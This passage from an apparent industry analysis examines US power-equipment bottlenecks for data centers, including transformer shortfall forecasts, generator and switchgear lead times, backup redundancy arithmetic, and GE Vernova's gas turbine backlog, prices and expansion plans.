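| Step-up transformers | 736 | 140 short |
| Substation transformers | 5,803 | 2,436 short |
| Three-phase padmount | 27,546 | 43,731 short |
| Single-phase padmount | 51,670 | 32,971 short |
| Pole-mounted | 43,858 | 7,915 surplus |

This forecast depends on demand leveling off. Wood Mackenzie expected demand for power transformers to be 21% higher in 2026 than in 2024, then to stay high but grow little because Congress had cut support for wind and solar power. It expected new factories to close most of the gap.

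The announced factories alone don't seem large enough to shrink the shortfall by the more than 6,000 power transformers required. Wood Mackenzie's chart of planned expansions shows at most about 1,000 extra transformers a year from 2024 to 2026, or 3,000 in total. Imports, existing plants or factories that companies had not yet announced would have to supply the rest.

Data centers are one reason the forecast for three-phase padmount transformers is worse. In April 2026, Wood Mackenzie predicted that the American market for data-center electrical equipment would grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*). But the biggest operators could need nearly 9,400 padmount units in 2030, only about 4% of the roughly 240,000 three-phase units that American buyers wanted in 2025. Far more will go to factories, smaller data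 centers and car chargers.

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) gives a more pessimistic forecast. Its model projects how much generation, data-center load and car charging the United States will add, and how much old equipment will wear out. It converts the equipment needed into tons of copper, steel and other metals, then estimates how much of each metal will reach manufacturers. When a metal runs short, the model gives priority to grid transformers, then to power plant equipment, and last to equipment for data centers and car chargers.

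In the model, the supply of grid transformers meets demand through 2030 if demand grows moderately. If demand grows quickly, supply is sufficient through 2029 but falls 14.5% short in 2030. That shortage grows to 25% if less reliable trading partners cut their shipments of materials by 70%, and shrinks to 5% if utilities use sensors to load their existing transformers more heavily and so need 10% fewer new ones. Dedicated data-center transformers are 40% short in 2030 even with moderate growth, largely because the model allocates supply to data centers last, although AI developers can often outbid other buyers.

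The model is a poor guide to when shortages occur. It shows no unmet demand in 2025 or 2026, when buyers were waiting more than two years, because it tracks metals but not factory capacity. Its shortages start in 2027 because demand for all the equipment it covers doubles in one year, from 254 to 504 GVA, even in the moderate case.

Its copper limit is also too rigid. At the study's assumed 66 tons per GVA, the 107 GVA of missing transformers in 2030 would need about 7,100 tons of copper, which would cost about $85 million at $12,000 a ton. The transformers would be worth about $2.9 billion at $8 million per 300 MVA, so manufacturers could easily outbid other users for copper. A lack of winding wire, steel or trained workers is a more plausible limit.

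The two forecasts differ more on demand than on supply. Wood Mackenzie's demand assumption will prove too low if transformer orders from data centers and gas plants more than replace the lost solar and wind orders. The firm's April 2026 forecast for data centers suggests this may happen.

Even if production catches up with new orders by 2030, buyers will still face a long queue. Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher expects supply constraints to last "well into the 2030s", despite a projected deficit of only 5% in 2030. Suppose manufacturers make 100 transformers a year and have a backlog of 250, so a new buyer waits two and a half years. If they raise output to 125 a year at the start of 2027 and new orders stay at 100, the backlog shrinks by 25 a year. At the start of 2030 it is 175, and a new buyer still waits about 17 months. The wait doesn't fall to one year until 2032, unless customers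 cancel orders.

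## Switchgear, UPS systems and backup generators since 2021

A utility may own the substation that serves a data center, but the data center's owner usually buys the switchgear, UPS systems and backup generators beyond it. Factories can usually increase production of this equipment faster than that of large transformers. By 2026, waits for switchgear and UPS systems in the Americas had mostly settled at 30 to 40 weeks, but large diesel generators still took about two years.

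### The first minute of an outage

In normal operation, utility power passes through medium-voltage switchgear and a transformer to low-voltage switchgear, which feeds the UPS units and the cooling equipment. Many UPS units convert the incoming alternating current to direct current and then back, with a battery connected between the two steps. If utility power fails, the battery supplies the second step, so power to the servers is not interrupted. Other units save energy by passing utility power straight through, and they switch to the battery only when that power fails.

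The control system typically waits a few seconds, because many faults on the grid clear by themselves. It then signals the engines to start and opens the utility-side breaker so that the generators can't push power back into a line that repair crews believe is dead.

The engines reach full speed after 10 to 30 seconds. The first generator to reach it connects to the switchgear, and each of the others must match its voltage, frequency and phase before connecting. A generator that connected out of phase could break its own shaft. The switchgear then restores the load in blocks over about the next 30 seconds, because taking it all at once would slow the engines. Cooling comes back early because AI servers can overheat within minutes. The UPS units gradually shift from their batteries to the generators.

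A data hall that draws 100 MW uses about 8.3 MWh in five minutes, which a room of batteries can supply. In a day it uses 2,400 MWh, nearly 300 times as much, so owners rely on diesel for long outages.

### How many generators a 100 MW hall needs

Engineers use N for the smallest number of units that can carry the full load. For a 100 MW hall with 3 MW generators, N is 34 (100 ÷ 3, rounded up). An N+1 design adds one spare. A 2N design has two complete systems that can each carry the full load, and each server has two power cords so it can run from either system.

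Shared-reserve designs are a compromise. The hall could have five 20 MW blocks with seven generators each, and a sixth group of seven generators that can take over from any block that fails.

| Design | Calculation | 3 MW generators |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 ÷ 3, rounded up | 34 |
| N+1 | 34 + 1 | 35 |
| Shared reserve, five blocks | 6 × 7 | 42 |
| 2N | 2 × 34 | 68 |

One spare among 35 generators gives less protection than it seems to. If each generator has a 1% chance of failing to start, and failures are independent, the hall at full load would run short of power in about 4.8% of outages because two or more generators would fail. A second spare would reduce this to about 0.6%, and a third to 0.05%.

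A few spare generators therefore cover most random failures, at far lower cost than the full second set that 2N requires. The stronger argument for 2N is that a fire or a wiring mistake can disable a whole group of generators at once, and that technicians sometimes have to shut down part of the system for maintenance.

Choosing two spares instead of 2N cuts the number of generators a 100 MW hall needs from 68 to 36. The 32 saved are nearly enough to back up another hall of that size, also with two spares.

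### Missing chips and small parts, 2021 to 2023

The pandemic caused the first shortages of this equipment, well before the AI boom. *Data Center Supply Chain Survey 2021* (2023), by the research and certification company Uptime Institute, covered 241 data-center operators in July and August 2021. More than two-thirds had experienced shortages or delays in the previous 18 months. Operators of large sites expected the shortages to last at least two or three more years.

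Uptime Institute's *Equipment shortages may ease soon* attributes the shortages to a lack of control chips and power electronics, which switchgear, UPS units and generators all need. A modern low-voltage breaker, for example, has a small processor that measures the current and triggers the cutoff. The factory can finish the cabinet, copper bars and contacts but can't ship the breaker without the processor. A UPS depends even more on electronics, because its main job is to convert one kind of current into another.

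One in five operators reported significant delays or disruptions in 2022, about 60% more than a year earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Data center supply chain disruptions on the rise* (2023). Generator makers were short of voltage regulators, air filters, valves and battery terminals. A generator has hundreds of parts, so even if each part is rarely late, many generators can be delayed. If a generator needs 300 parts and each has a 99.5% chance of arriving on time, all 300 will be on time for only about 22% of generators.

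By late 2023, delays had become fewer and milder, according to Uptime Institute's *Equipment prices rise despite supply chain improvements* (2024). But some operators had put off construction because UPS systems and cooling equipment had become more expensive.

Component shortages still occur. In October 2026 the American supplier Hubbell said it expected to resolve a temporary shortage of meter components by the end of the year (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). The 80% figure in the title comes from Hubbell and suggests that demand had become a bigger problem than parts.

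### Lead times from 2024 to 2026

Waits for large generators in the Americas rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, according to *Supply chain* (2026) by the construction consultancy Linesight. Linesight tracks lead times for data-center equipment by region using its own market data, and it also surveyed companies across the supply chain in the second quarter of 2026.

| Equipment | Region | Lead time | Period | Source |
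|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large generators | Americas | 60 to 70 weeks | 2024 | Linesight |
| Large generators | Americas | 100 to 105 weeks | 2025 to early 2026 | Linesight |
| Large generators | Europe | Over 100 weeks | 2026 | Linesight |
| Large generators | Asia-Pacific and the Gulf | 55 to 60 weeks | 2024 | Linesight |
| Large generators | Asia-Pacific and the Gulf | 85 to 90 weeks | 2025 to early 2026 | Linesight |
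| Switchgear, all types | United States | 44 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Low- and medium-voltage switchgear | Americas | Mostly low 30s to 40 weeks | 2026 | Linesight |
| UPS systems | Americas | Mostly low 30s to 40 weeks | 2026 | Linesight |

Linesight doesn't distinguish quoted lead times from actual ones. Its latest generator figures are almost certainly quotes, because a generator ordered in early 2026 with a 100-week wait won't arrive until 2028.

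Some waits for switchgear are much longer than Linesight's typical range. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* reports waits of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear in North America, and The Next Web reported that some suppliers had no spare production capacity until after 2028.

Uptime Institute surveyed operators in September and October 2025, and 39% reported no supply chain disruption in the previous 18 months, up from 31% in 2021 and 23% in 2022 (*Supply chains show signs of stability, but delays persist*, 2025). This was the best result in five years, but waits for large generators had just passed 100 weeks.

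Both findings can be true, because an operator who orders a generator two years ahead and receives it on time has had a long wait but no disruption. The survey is better evidence about ordinary data centers than about the largest AI projects, because it includes few builders of AI campuses. Among respondents to one question, companies that run data centers for their own use outnumbered those that rent out space by about three to one. Only about a fifth of respondents to another question were in North America.

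Even in this sample, late equipment was the leading cause of project delays. More than 40% of respondents cited manufacturing or equipment delays in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the share that cited a lack of power.

It is less clear whether UPS supply is improving. Linesight sees it stabilizing, but in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Spending and Supply Chain Survey*, 35% of operators who had suffered disruptions named UPS systems, more than named any other facilities equipment. Uptime's respondents may have been describing orders they placed many months earlier, or smaller models that compete for the same electronics.

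### Why large generators became the scarcest item

Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce Power Systems make many of the world's large backup generators. Caterpillar's backlog of large piston engines has grown to more than 3.5 times its January 2024 level, with some orders for delivery well into 2028, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). By August the company was taking orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Morningstar's *Caterpillar Earnings*.

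Caterpillar's total backlog nearly doubled in a year, from $39.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Construction Dive) to $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*). The total is a poor measure of the wait for a generator because it includes excavators, mining trucks and gas turbines. The 2026 backlog equaled about 11 months of sales at that quarter's rate, far less than the quoted wait for a large generator.

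Data centers also compete with other buyers for Caterpillar's large engines, which drive gas compressors and mining equipment as well as generators. More data-center developers want engines as their main source of power. Caterpillar's chief executive, Joseph Creed, said in April 2026 that these customers were still buying backup equipment, so on-site power had not reduced demand for it.

Large engines are also harder to make than switchgear. A 3 MW diesel typically has 16 or 20 cylinders in one iron block that weighs several tonnes. A foundry pours the iron around sand cores that leave passages for coolant and oil, then lets the block cool slowly so that it doesn't crack. A hidden flaw can ruin the whole block. Few foundries can make castings of this size, and they also supply makers of ships, locomotives and mining machines.

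The factory then runs the finished generator at full load, which requires a test cell with fuel, cooling, exhaust pipes and equipment to absorb 3 MW. A cell that could test two generators a day, 250 days a year, would handle 500 a year. Makers rarely disclose which step limits their output, but Caterpillar's plans suggest that assembly and testing matter. It intends to use part of its plant in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, as a second assembly and test site for its 3600 series of large engines, according to AlphaSense's *Caterpillar Inc Earnings*. That site will mainly support engines for gas compression, so it would help data centers only indirectly.

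### How fast the makers are expanding

Caterpillar announced its first expansion of large-engine production in January 2024 and later aimed to double its 2024 capacity. In April 2026 it raised the target to nearly three times the 2024 level. Most of the additional spending will come between 2027 and 2029, but chief executive Joe Creed hoped to ship the first extra engines in 2027. Manufacturing Dive reported that the company did not disclose the cost of the new expansion. Caterpillar's total capital spending outside financial services was expected to reach about $3.5 billion in 2026.

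Creed estimated that the new investment alone would add 15 GW of annual capacity, or 5,000 generators of 3 MW a year. That is enough for about 140 halls of 100 MW, with one spare generator per hall. Data centers won't get all of them, because the new capacity will also serve oil and gas companies and mines.

Tripling capacity may not shorten the queue much. If the backlog stayed at 3.5 times its January 2024 level and output reached three times its 2024 level, a new buyer would wait about 17% longer than in early 2024. This estimate is rough because some of the backlog's growth may come from higher prices rather than more engines, and because some customers have asked for delivery in later years and so may not be ahead of the new buyer.

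Cummins said on May 21, 2026, that it would add capacity for large engines to serve both mining and power generation, but it gave no cost or production target. Its third-quarter revenue rose 13% from a year earlier to $9.4 billion, and its chief executive, Jennifer Rumsey, attributed exceptionally strong demand for power equipment to data centers, according to Mojo 102.9's *Cummins reports strong 3rd quarter* (2026).

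Many smaller suppliers are expanding as well. Linesight reported that more than 80% of suppliers of equipment with long lead times were investing in new or larger facilities in 2026, and expected this to relieve some of the pressure in late 2026 and 2027. But more of them were already running close to full capacity, so new orders could absorb much of the extra output.

### Why these factories can grow sooner

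Switchgear and UPS factories mainly assemble parts that other companies make. Workers bolt breakers and copper bars into steel cabinets, connect the control wires and test the result. If parts are available, a company can increase output by adding a second shift or renting another building. It doesn't need the vacuum ovens and million-volt test bays of a transformer factory, and a cabinet doesn't occupy the test area for a week, as a transformer can.

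Engine makers can sometimes reuse old plants and designs. Caterpillar converted a closed marine-engine plant, according to Morningstar. *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company is also restarting production of a 10 MW gas engine it stopped making in 2022. Restarting a known design avoids much of the engineering and certification a new engine would need. By comparison, Siemens Energy's new transformer factory in North Carolina should take about three years from announcement to first production.

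Caterpillar is also taking a smaller financial risk than transformer makers. It expects its whole investment in large engines to pay for itself by the end of the decade, and it can sell the engines to other industries if data-center orders fall. Transformer factories take much longer to pay for themselves, so their owners need demand to last longer. Caterpillar could still lose money if data centers, oil companies and mines all cut orders at once.

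Adding assembly lines increases output only if suppliers can expand too. Medium-voltage breakers, for example, need vacuum interrupters, sealed ceramic bottles in which the contacts separate. Specialized factories make these under very clean conditions, and a switchgear company can't easily substitute another model because it would have to retest the breaker. Similarly, Caterpillar can reopen a large-engine assembly plant within a year or two, but it will ship few extra engines if its foundries can't cast enough blocks.

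### Buying in bulk

Large developers try to avoid the queue by signing framework agreements. The customer commits to a volume over several years, and the manufacturer reserves production and agrees on a formula for future prices. Caterpillar's agreement with the power company PROPWR, for example, covers up to 2.1 GW of gas generators over five years. These generators are for main power rather than backup, but the same large-engine business makes both.

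Caterpillar adds PROPWR's orders to its backlog gradually, as the customer places them, so the published backlog can leave out engines that a large customer already expects to receive. By April 2026, Caterpillar had signed six agreements, each for at least 1 GW of main power, so a small buyer could face more competition than the backlog shows.

Bulk buying works best with standard models. Ten 100 MW halls, each with one spare generator, would need 350 generators in total. If all 350 are identical, the developer can order them before choosing the sites and send them wherever construction is furthest along, so a delay at one site doesn't leave generators unused. Custom controls, fuel tanks or sound enclosures make this harder, as do local limits on exhaust emissions.

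Ordering generators early costs much less than delaying a data center. Suppose a generator costs $2 million and capital costs 8% a year. Holding 35 generators for six months would cost $2.8 million, while leaving one finished AI building idle would cost about $6 million a week. A developer who fears even a short delay has reason to buy early. But when many developers do this, other buyers wait longer.

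Higher prices have done little to discourage AI developers. Linesight's price indices for generators, electrical skids and low-voltage switchgear in Europe rise only about 17 to 19% between early 2024 and late 2026, with the last part of the period forecast. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's total cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, so even a much larger increase would deter few developers. Instead of raising prices sharply, manufacturers have mostly let the queue grow, which favors customers who can commit early.

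### Factory-built power modules

Some developers buy switchgear, UPS units and transformers already mounted together on a steel frame, called a skid, or inside a container. Workers wire and test these modules in a factory while another crew puts up the building. At the site, electricians mainly connect the cables and check that the modules work together. This reduces the need for electricians where several campuses are under construction at once.

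A module can't leave the factory before its slowest part arrives. Suppose the UPS takes 35 weeks to arrive, the switchgear 40 and the transformer 46. If factory assembly takes 10 weeks and site connection another 4, the module is ready in week 60. If electricians instead need 18 weeks to install the separate parts in a finished building, the equipment is ready in week 64. The module saves four weeks, but the developer still waits 46 weeks for the transformer.

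Linesight found that skids and modules remained exposed to delays for this reason, and that their price increases were among the largest for electrical equipment in the Americas. Building them also requires skilled factory workers, so a developer who uses them to avoid a shortage of electricians at the site may face a shortage of assembly capacity elsewhere. Modules are most useful when a shortage of site labor, rather than of equipment, would delay the opening.

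## The gas turbine order rush since 2024

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had contracts for 116 GW of gas turbines, about twice as much as a year earlier, and customers were signing contracts for delivery in 2031. Few buyers of large transformers have to wait that long. Siemens Energy recently reported record profits, helped by turbine sales, and Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has become a serious competitor in the United States. Turbine makers are expanding, but not fast enough to keep up with new orders.

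### Firm orders and reservations

On its July earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) reported 53 GW of firm gas turbine orders and 63 GW of slot reservations. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, describes the combined amount as an order backlog. The September 2025 split in the table comes from Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025), and the December total comes from GE Vernova's annual results (2026).

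| End of | Firm backlog | Reservations | Total | New contracts in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 29 GW | 33 GW | 62 GW | 12 GW |
| December 2025 | About half | About half | 83 GW | Low 20s |
| March 2026 | 44 GW | 56 GW | 100 GW | About 20 GW |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW | 20 GW |

The March figure for new contracts is an estimate. The total rose by 17 GW that quarter, and GE Vernova was shipping about 3 GW a quarter.

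Most of GE Vernova's new gas turbine business starts as reservations. In the second quarter of 2026, the company shipped 3 GW and its firm backlog still grew by 9 GW, so it must have booked about 12 GW of firm orders. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that customers converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders, leaving only about 2 GW from buyers who had not reserved first. Reservations grew by 7 GW despite these conversions, so customers must have made about 17 GW of new ones.

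GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company doesn't count an order as firm until the customer has a realistic schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor, so some orders remain reservations for reasons unrelated to turbines. At 10 GW a quarter, customers would need about a year and a half to convert all 63 GW of reservations to firm orders. Strazik expected conversions to speed up in the second half of 2026, enough for firm orders to overtake reservations.

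Few customers seem to have dropped out so far. Adding 20 GW of new contracts to the March total of 100 GW and subtracting 3 GW of shipments gives 117 GW, within rounding of the 116 GW that GE Vernova reported. But a customer can hold a reservation for years before having to place a firm order or give it up, so this is only weak evidence that the 63 GW of reservations will become orders.

GE Vernova's new gas turbine contracts slowed in the third quarter, the period covered by Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's results, puts contracts signed since January at 52 GW. If about 40 GW of that came in the first half, the third quarter brought about 12 GW. That would still be more than twice the 5 GW that GE Vernova planned to ship in those three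 months.

The company has repeatedly underestimated demand. According to Utility Dive (2025), Strazik expected in October 2025 to have about 70 GW under contract by December, but the actual figure was 83 GW. Its forecast for the end of 2026 rose from at least 110 GW to 125 GW in July and 130 GW in October.

Dollar figures are harder to interpret because they include more than gas turbines. The power division's total orders grew from $7.1 billion to $16.7 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker* describes these as gas turbine orders, but they also include maintenance and nuclear and hydroelectric equipment. ServerNews reports a $197 billion backlog for the whole company, but $93 billion of that is for services and the rest includes transformers and switchgear.

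GE Vernova took orders for 52 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and shipped 13. In all of 2002, at the peak of the earlier boom, GE shipped 323. Today's largest models produce about twice as much power as the models common then, so shipments have fallen less in total power than in units, but the company is still rebuilding manufacturing capacity it once had.

### Who is buying

GE Vernova attributes about 20% of demand to data centers and 80% to what it calls traditional customers. The company has about 100 customers in 26 countries. ServerNews interprets the 20% as a share of those customers, but the company's wording could also mean a share of the gigawatts.

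The second reading fits an older figure better. Particle News reported that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud and AI data centers, held about a third of paid reservations in October 2025. Reservations then totaled 33 GW, so hyperscalers held about 11 GW, or 18% of everything under contract. If the share was still about 20% in June 2026, data centers accounted for roughly 23 GW of the 116 GW.

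The 20% share probably understates data centers' effect, since a utility that builds a gas plant because several data centers have asked it for power counts as a traditional customer in these figures. The upper limit is the share of all contracts that depends on expected data-center growth, which nobody outside the utilities can easily measure.

Much of the demand has little to do with AI. Taiwan has more than 10 GW of GE Vernova's large turbines running or under contract, as it replaces coal and nuclear plants with gas. Strazik also described strong demand in Saudi Arabia, which wants to burn less oil for electricity, and in Mexico, where the government is rebuilding the grid. GE Vernova signed contracts in Brazil and Qatar in the second quarter. If AI companies stopped buying turbines, these customers' orders would still fill several years of production.

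### How long is the queue?

In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) expected to end the year with about 80 GW of gas turbines under contract and to be producing 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 80 GW would take about four years to produce. But GE Vernova had not yet reached that rate, and at about 3 GW a quarter, the same 80 GW would have taken almost seven years.

By the end of June 2026, the same division gave 5.8 years (116 GW ÷ 20 GW a year). This is too long, because output should keep growing. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it makes 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in both 2028 and 2029, and 30 GW a year from 2030, it will have shipped 108 GW by the end of 2030 and will ship the last of the 116 GW around April 2031. This agrees with the company's statement that its contracts run into 2031.

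| Assumption | GW ahead of a new buyer | Wait from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 20 GW a year | 116 | 5.8 years |
| Output grows as planned | 116 | 4.8 years |
| Each increase comes a year late | 116 | 5.1 years |
| As planned, and a quarter of reservations drop out | 100 | 4.2 years |
| As planned, and half of reservations drop out | 84.5 | 3.7 years |
| As planned, and every reservation drops out | 53 | 2.5 years |

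Losing half the reservations takes off about a year, while delaying both planned expansions by a year adds only about four months. The last row is a lower limit rather than a forecast, because customers converted 10 GW of reservations in a single quarter.

Even many cancellations might not help a new buyer much, because GE Vernova can offer an empty 2029 slot to a customer with a 2031 reservation, who would gladly take it. New buyers would benefit fully only if total demand fell. If some reservations are duplicates, though, cancellations could shorten several makers' queues at once.

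The queue will be longer by the end of 2026. If GE Vernova's queue reaches 130 GW, the company will need all of its planned output from 2027 through 2031 and a little of 2032 to fill it, so a customer signing in December would wait about five years. In July the company was more optimistic, expecting to have sold most of its 2030 output and more than half of its 2031 output by the end of the year. Some earlier slots are probably still open because buyers want particular models at particular times.

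Strazik said a heavy-duty turbine can need another 18 months at the site after delivery before it starts operating, compared with perhaps six for an aeroderivative, a smaller turbine based on an aircraft engine. A large turbine that ships in late 2031 might therefore produce its first power in 2033. A new heavy-duty turbine from GE Vernova won't help an AI developer open a campus in 2028 unless the developer reserved it some time ago.

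### Turbine prices and plant costs

GE Vernova's orders for gas power equipment in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those in the last quarter of 2025. ServerNews puts the average price per kilowatt in 2026 almost 50% above the 2025 average. Both figures can be right if prices were already rising during 2025, so that last-quarter orders cost about 25% more than the year's average (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

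Part of the increase came from a change in what customers bought. They ordered more aeroderivatives, which cost more per kilowatt, and more of the steam turbines and other equipment that a combined-cycle plant needs. GE Vernova named both as reasons for the second-quarter increase. Customers were also converting slots they had reserved at higher prices during 2025 into orders, so part of the rise reflects deals made months earlier.

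Turbines account for less than half the cost of a gas plant. An illustrative combined-cycle plant might cost $2,000 per kilowatt, with $500 for turbines and generators and $1,500 for construction and everything else. A 50% increase in turbine and generator prices would add $250, raising the cost of the plant by 12.5%. A 17% increase in the other costs would add about the same amount. If turbine and generator prices doubled, the plant would cost 25% more. When a utility says the cost of a new gas plant has doubled, most of the increase probably comes from labor, contractors, other equipment and financing.

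Contractors are also scarce. Like turbine makers, the companies that design and build power stations shrank when few customers wanted gas plants, and they now have more work than their crews can handle. Strazik said some customers are using aeroderivatives as a stopgap while they secure contractors for the early 2030s. GE Vernova has also been talking with construction companies in Southeast Asia about building gas plants elsewhere. If contractors can't keep up, faster turbine production will leave projects waiting for construction crews instead of turbines.

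An extra $250 per kilowatt adds $250 million to the cost of a 1,000 MW plant. That is less than 1% of the cost of an AI campus of similar size, but it comes to $500 per customer for a utility with 500,000 customers.

### How the makers are expanding

GE Vernova has raised its target for annual gas turbine output twice since late 2025. The original target was 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, and Strazik said in July that the company was on track to go from about 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW. In December 2025 the company raised the target to 24 GW by 2028. According to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* (2025), about 2 GW of the extra 4 GW would come from Belfort, France, which makes older industrial models, and the rest from South Carolina. In July 2026 the company raised the target again, to 30 GW in 2030.

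It plans to do all this without a new factory. By July it had installed 325 new machines in its gas turbine plants, and it expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. These should be enough for 20 GW a year and much of the increase to 24 GW. The company will need more machines for 30 GW, but it intends to fit them in its existing buildings by rearranging production and automating more of the work. In early July it bought Robotech Automation, a small robotics engineering company, partly for this purpose.

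Strazik told a conference in September that GE Vernova was accelerating its gas capacity additions by 50%, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. Going from 20 to 30 GW is also a 50% increase, so he was probably describing the July plan rather than a further increase.

Siemens Energy made a record profit of €4.1 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2026, and its workforce is growing, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro*. Gas turbines and grid equipment benefited most from rising demand, *Siemens Energy nach dem Rekordjahr* (2026) reports. The profit margin more than doubled to 12.4%, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026), partly because the company's troubled wind business returned to break-even.

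Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is upgrading its turbine production to serve AI data centers, according to ServerNews. The upgrade could range from a few new machine tools to a new assembly hall, so buyers would do better to ask Mitsubishi for a delivery date than to infer one from the plan.

### Blades, rotors and workers

GE Vernova can install machine tools faster than its suppliers can make more castings and forgings. Strazik said the parts for the 2028 increase will arrive in 2027. A supplier that hasn't started expanding by the end of 2026 is therefore unlikely to contribute much to it.

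The blades and vanes nearest the flame are the hardest parts to cast. Blades spin with the rotor, and vanes stay still and direct hot gas onto them. To cast a single-crystal blade, a foundry first makes a ceramic core in the shape of the finished part's cooling channels and molds wax around it. Workers dip the wax in liquid ceramic many times to build a shell, then melt the wax out. They pour molten nickel alloy into the shell under vacuum and lower the shell slowly out of the furnace's hot zone, so that the metal hardens from one end to the other. A narrow spiral passage at the bottom of the shell lets only one crystal grow into the blade. The foundry then dissolves the core and inspects the part with X-rays.

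A stray crystal, a crack or a slightly shifted core can turn a turbine blade into scrap. Large blades are harder to make because they take longer to solidify and defects have more room to form. A foundry that buys another furnace also needs people who know how to run it, and may scrap many blades before getting a new part right.

The jet engine makers that share these foundries also have long order books, and they buy spare blades for as long as an engine flies. A foundry can't always move its furnaces from one kind of blade to the other, but its engineers and inspectors can work on either. Gas turbine makers therefore have to offer these suppliers prices and contract lengths that compete with those in aerospace. GE Aerospace, now a separate company from GE Vernova, competes with it for these suppliers.

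A turbine maker builds a rotor by joining many large forged discs. To make each disc, a steelmaker casts a very clean ingot, and a giant press squeezes it into shape, closing small voids and refining the grain of the metal. The disc then goes through long heat treatments and ultrasonic inspection, because a hidden flaw could make it burst at full speed. Only a few forges in the world can handle the largest pieces, and they also make parts for steam turbines and nuclear plants. After assembling the rotor, the turbine maker has to spin it in a reinforced chamber to balance it, so the number of chambers can also limit output.

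Existing turbines will also need more of these parts. GE Vernova has 130 of its largest model, the HA, in operation, and 325 either operating or under contract. An HA that runs continuously needs a major overhaul about every four years, which means about 33 overhauls a year for today's fleet and 81 once all 325 are running. Strazik expects to need some of the new capacity for this work by the mid-2030s, and until then it can go to new turbines.

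Finding skilled workers seems to be less of an obstacle, at least at GE Vernova. The company began hiring early for the increase from 15 to 20 GW and trained new employees beside experienced ones. This raised costs while the trainees produced little, but margins still grew. Suppliers may find this harder, because not all of them have customers who pay years in advance.

### Doosan and the Chinese makers

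Long queues have given newer makers a chance to win orders. Doosan Enerbility, better known for nuclear and coal plant equipment, completed its first large gas turbine of its own design in 2019. By November 2026 it had overtaken Siemens Energy in American gas turbine orders, according to a headline in ServerNews. American customers' willingness to buy from Doosan at all is a real change, but the ranking can change with a few big contracts, since one campus may order several turbines at once. Siemens Energy may also be taking fewer American orders because its factories are already full.

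A design with no operating record looks less risky when the alternative is waiting until 2031. A utility may still prefer to wait, because it will own the plant for decades and regulators may ask why it chose an unproven machine. An AI developer whose computers will be outdated in a few years has more reason to take the first turbine available. Doosan also has its own large forging plant in South Korea, so it depends less on outside suppliers for rotors, though it still needs blades.

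China's Dongfang Electric, Harbin Electric and Shanghai Electric can build large gas turbines. They learned much of the business by working with Mitsubishi, GE and Siemens, and Chinese companies are now developing their own large designs. They are unlikely to sell many in the United States, where President Trump's August 2026 order may block their turbines. Their sales elsewhere could still help American buyers, because a customer in Central Asia or the Gulf who buys a Chinese turbine instead of one from GE Vernova leaves a production slot for someone else.

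### Does capacity discipline still hold?

GE Vernova is signing contracts for turbines much faster than it plans to build them. It signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of almost 70 GW a year, and plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030. But that target is two and a half times the company's shipping rate in early 2026, and it was not in the plan eight months before GE Vernova announced it. This is much more expansion than one would expect from a company determined not to repeat the 2000s.

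GE Vernova seems to expand when its queue gets long enough. On the July call, Joe Ritchie of Goldman Sachs recalled the company saying it might add capacity once contracts exceeded about five times annual output. By the time of the call, they had reached 5.8 times. At 30 GW a year, the same contracts would equal 3.9 years of production, so the company may be under little pressure to announce another increase soon.

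Turbine makers' spending looks cautious. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was about $10 billion, much of it from customers' down payments. It returned about $4 billion to shareholders and spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment across all its businesses. Siemens Energy has announced additional share buybacks of up to €9 billion, more than twice its record annual profit. If the companies expected to need several new factories, they would probably keep more of that money.

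Low spending may have causes other than restraint, though. Putting machines into an existing building is much cheaper than building a new one, and more money wouldn't immediately produce more single-crystal blades. If castings are the limit until 2028, GE Vernova could build a second plant in South Carolina and still ship few extra turbines before then. A better criticism is that the turbine makers could spend some of their cash on furnaces and presses for their suppliers. GE Vernova says it has secured much of the supply it needs for 30 GW.

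Down payments have also made expansion less risky. The $500 million production line in the earlier example earned $200 million a year at full capacity. If customers place firm orders for three years of output before the line opens, it will earn $600 million and make a profit even if nobody orders another turbine. A cautious company would then expand, while one trying to keep turbines scarce would still hold back.

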